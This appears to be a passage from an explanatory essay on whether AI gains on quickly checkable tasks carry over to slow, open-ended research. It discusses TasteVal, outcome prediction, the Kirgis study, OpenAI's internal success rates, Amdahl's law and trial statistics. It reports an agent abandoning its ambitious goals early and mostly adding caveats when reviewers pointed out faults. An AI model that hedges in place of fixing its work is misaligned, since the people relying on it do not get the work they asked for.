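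Opus 5.0 did better at higher reasoning settings, which suggests that reasoning helps it choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then did not let it sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It often predicted numerical results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a further 38%, although the interval runs from a 14% decrease to a 118% increase.

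These results may not come from transfer. Scoring a *TasteVal* submission typically takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, so companies could train their models on very similar tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn think the improvement may be a by-product of better general ability, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training to settle the question.

To bring four of the tasks closer to the conditions of slow research, the researchers hid the scoring rule and the data that models normally use to check their progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scoring rule available. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain,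 while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems better at building a substitute for a missing measurement, a skill that is valuable wherever the real outcome comes late.

Models may also learn habits on fast tasks that would hurt their performance elsewhere. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Rarely repeating runs does limited harm when scores contain little noise, but in biology it could lead a laboratory to spend months following up a chance result.

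### Predicting results nobody has published

A model that can predict an experiment's result can sometimes skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with 1,173 experiments from their own project, whose results the models could not have read. Each model received a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier ones from the same attempt, then predicted the new score. The researchers divided the prediction's error by the typical change between successive scores in that attempt.

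Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Errors have fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and the fitted trend would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. Models are therefore improving much more slowly at predicting results than at saving experimental time, although the two measures use different scales.

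Predictions from broad knowledge can be very good in some fields. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 came out in 2023, before large-scale training on checkable problems became common, so practice in mathematics is unlikely to explain much of this success. The internet contains a vast amount of text expressing people's opinions, but nothing comparable about how a newly designed protein will behave.

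### The "growing chasm"

Sceptics argue that AI's progress on tasks that can be checked quickly gives a misleading impression of its progress on other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that most tests of whether it can automate AI research cover only the verifiable part of that research.

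The main evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a pair of experiments based on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits to answer each question and write its own paper. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

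The agent did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, then discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

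The agent misjudged which evidence would settle the question, even though it could run experiments at any time and received repeated criticism, so slow feedback didn't cause these failures. Practice on tasks with a fixed score does little to teach a model this judgment, because someone else has already decided what counts as success. A clinical trial, by contrast, has a clear measure of success but a long wait for results. Kirgis and colleagues' findings therefore apply most directly to fields such as business strategy, where outcomes are slow and people disagree about what to measure.

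The experiments don't show that the gap is growing. They cover two papers, use models that are now outdated, and include no earlier measurement for comparison. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could show whether open-ended research is falling behind.

Anthropic's TASTE test measures another kind of judgement that is hard to check. A model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the reference answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original comparison, scored 60% with maximum reasoning. With 92 pairs, that is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The test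 measures agreement with experts' opinions, so even a perfect score would not show whether the preferred proposals lead to better discoveries.

Companies' internal records cover a much wider range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's coding agents perform in its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates for tasks completed without human help:

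| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the longer tasks rose from 57% to 76% of the rate on the shorter ones. This is some evidence against a widening gap, but a long task may still have a clear test of success. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

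Success rates across different kinds of work don't follow ease of checking very closely either. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Developers can test such code for speed and correct output, so these failures probably come more from the difficulty of the work than from slow or unclear feedback.

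### Objective answers that still need a laboratory

Some researchers believe that an objective answer matters more than a fast one. In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Pandey (2025), who works at Periodic Labs, writes that "verifiability makes physics as hill-climbable as math or coding". To *hill-climb* is to improve step by step by following a score. In Pandey's example, a language model already trained on physics data proposes new superconductors and earns a higher reward for a higher critical temperature. A simulator gives quick estimates of that temperature, and robots make some of the materials and measure the true value.

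A measured critical temperature is hard to dispute and shows how much better one material is than another, which avoids the disagreements about quality that trouble open-ended research. But in Pandey's approach, robots still have to mix, heat and measure a sample to find the true value. The simulator can grade as many answers as is possible in mathematics only where its theory is reliable. Physicists still have no agreed theory of the copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures, so simulations are weakest for some of the discoveries Pandey most wants.

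General ability can help a model choose better materials to test. If the 2.3-fold saving in *TasteVal* applied to the number of laboratory rounds, a project that needed 17 rounds of 21 days would need only seven or eight and would finish in about five months instead of a year. Each round would still take 21 days. Nobody knows whether the saving would carry over, because the models in *TasteVal* also saved time in ways specific to computing.

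### How much real feedback remains

Faster thinking shortens a project only as far as its slowest steps allow. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this point with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. In GPT-5's protein project, f was about 97%, so making everything except the reactions 100 times faster would have shortened the work 27-fold. If a new drug needs four years of research and six years of trials, making the research 100 times faster reduces the total from ten years to just over six, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

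Better judgement can also reduce the number of failed trials. If a model chose drugs well enough that half of those entering trials succeeded, instead of about one in 15, companies would need to test only two for each success. They would still have to wait for patients' outcomes in the successful drug's trial.

A trustworthy prediction could shorten even that trial, if regulators accepted it as evidence. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

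odds after the trial = odds before the trial × strength of the trial's evidence

Suppose regulators want to be 99% sure that a drug works, which means odds of 99 to 1. A drug with a 10% chance of working before the trial has odds of 1 to 9, so the trial must multiply them by 891. A drug with a 90% chance starts at 9 to 1, so the trial must multiply them by 11. Because each patient's result multiplies the odds, the number of patients needed grows with the logarithm of this factor, and the second drug needs about 35% as many patients as the first.

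However, regulators could rely on the 90% only after checking the model's earlier predictions against real trials. If it predicted success for 29 drugs and all 29 worked, they could be about 95% confident that such predictions are right at least 90% of the time. The 29 trials could run side by side, so building this record need not take much longer than the slowest trial. But, as with surrogate endpoints, a record built on one kind of drug may not apply to another.
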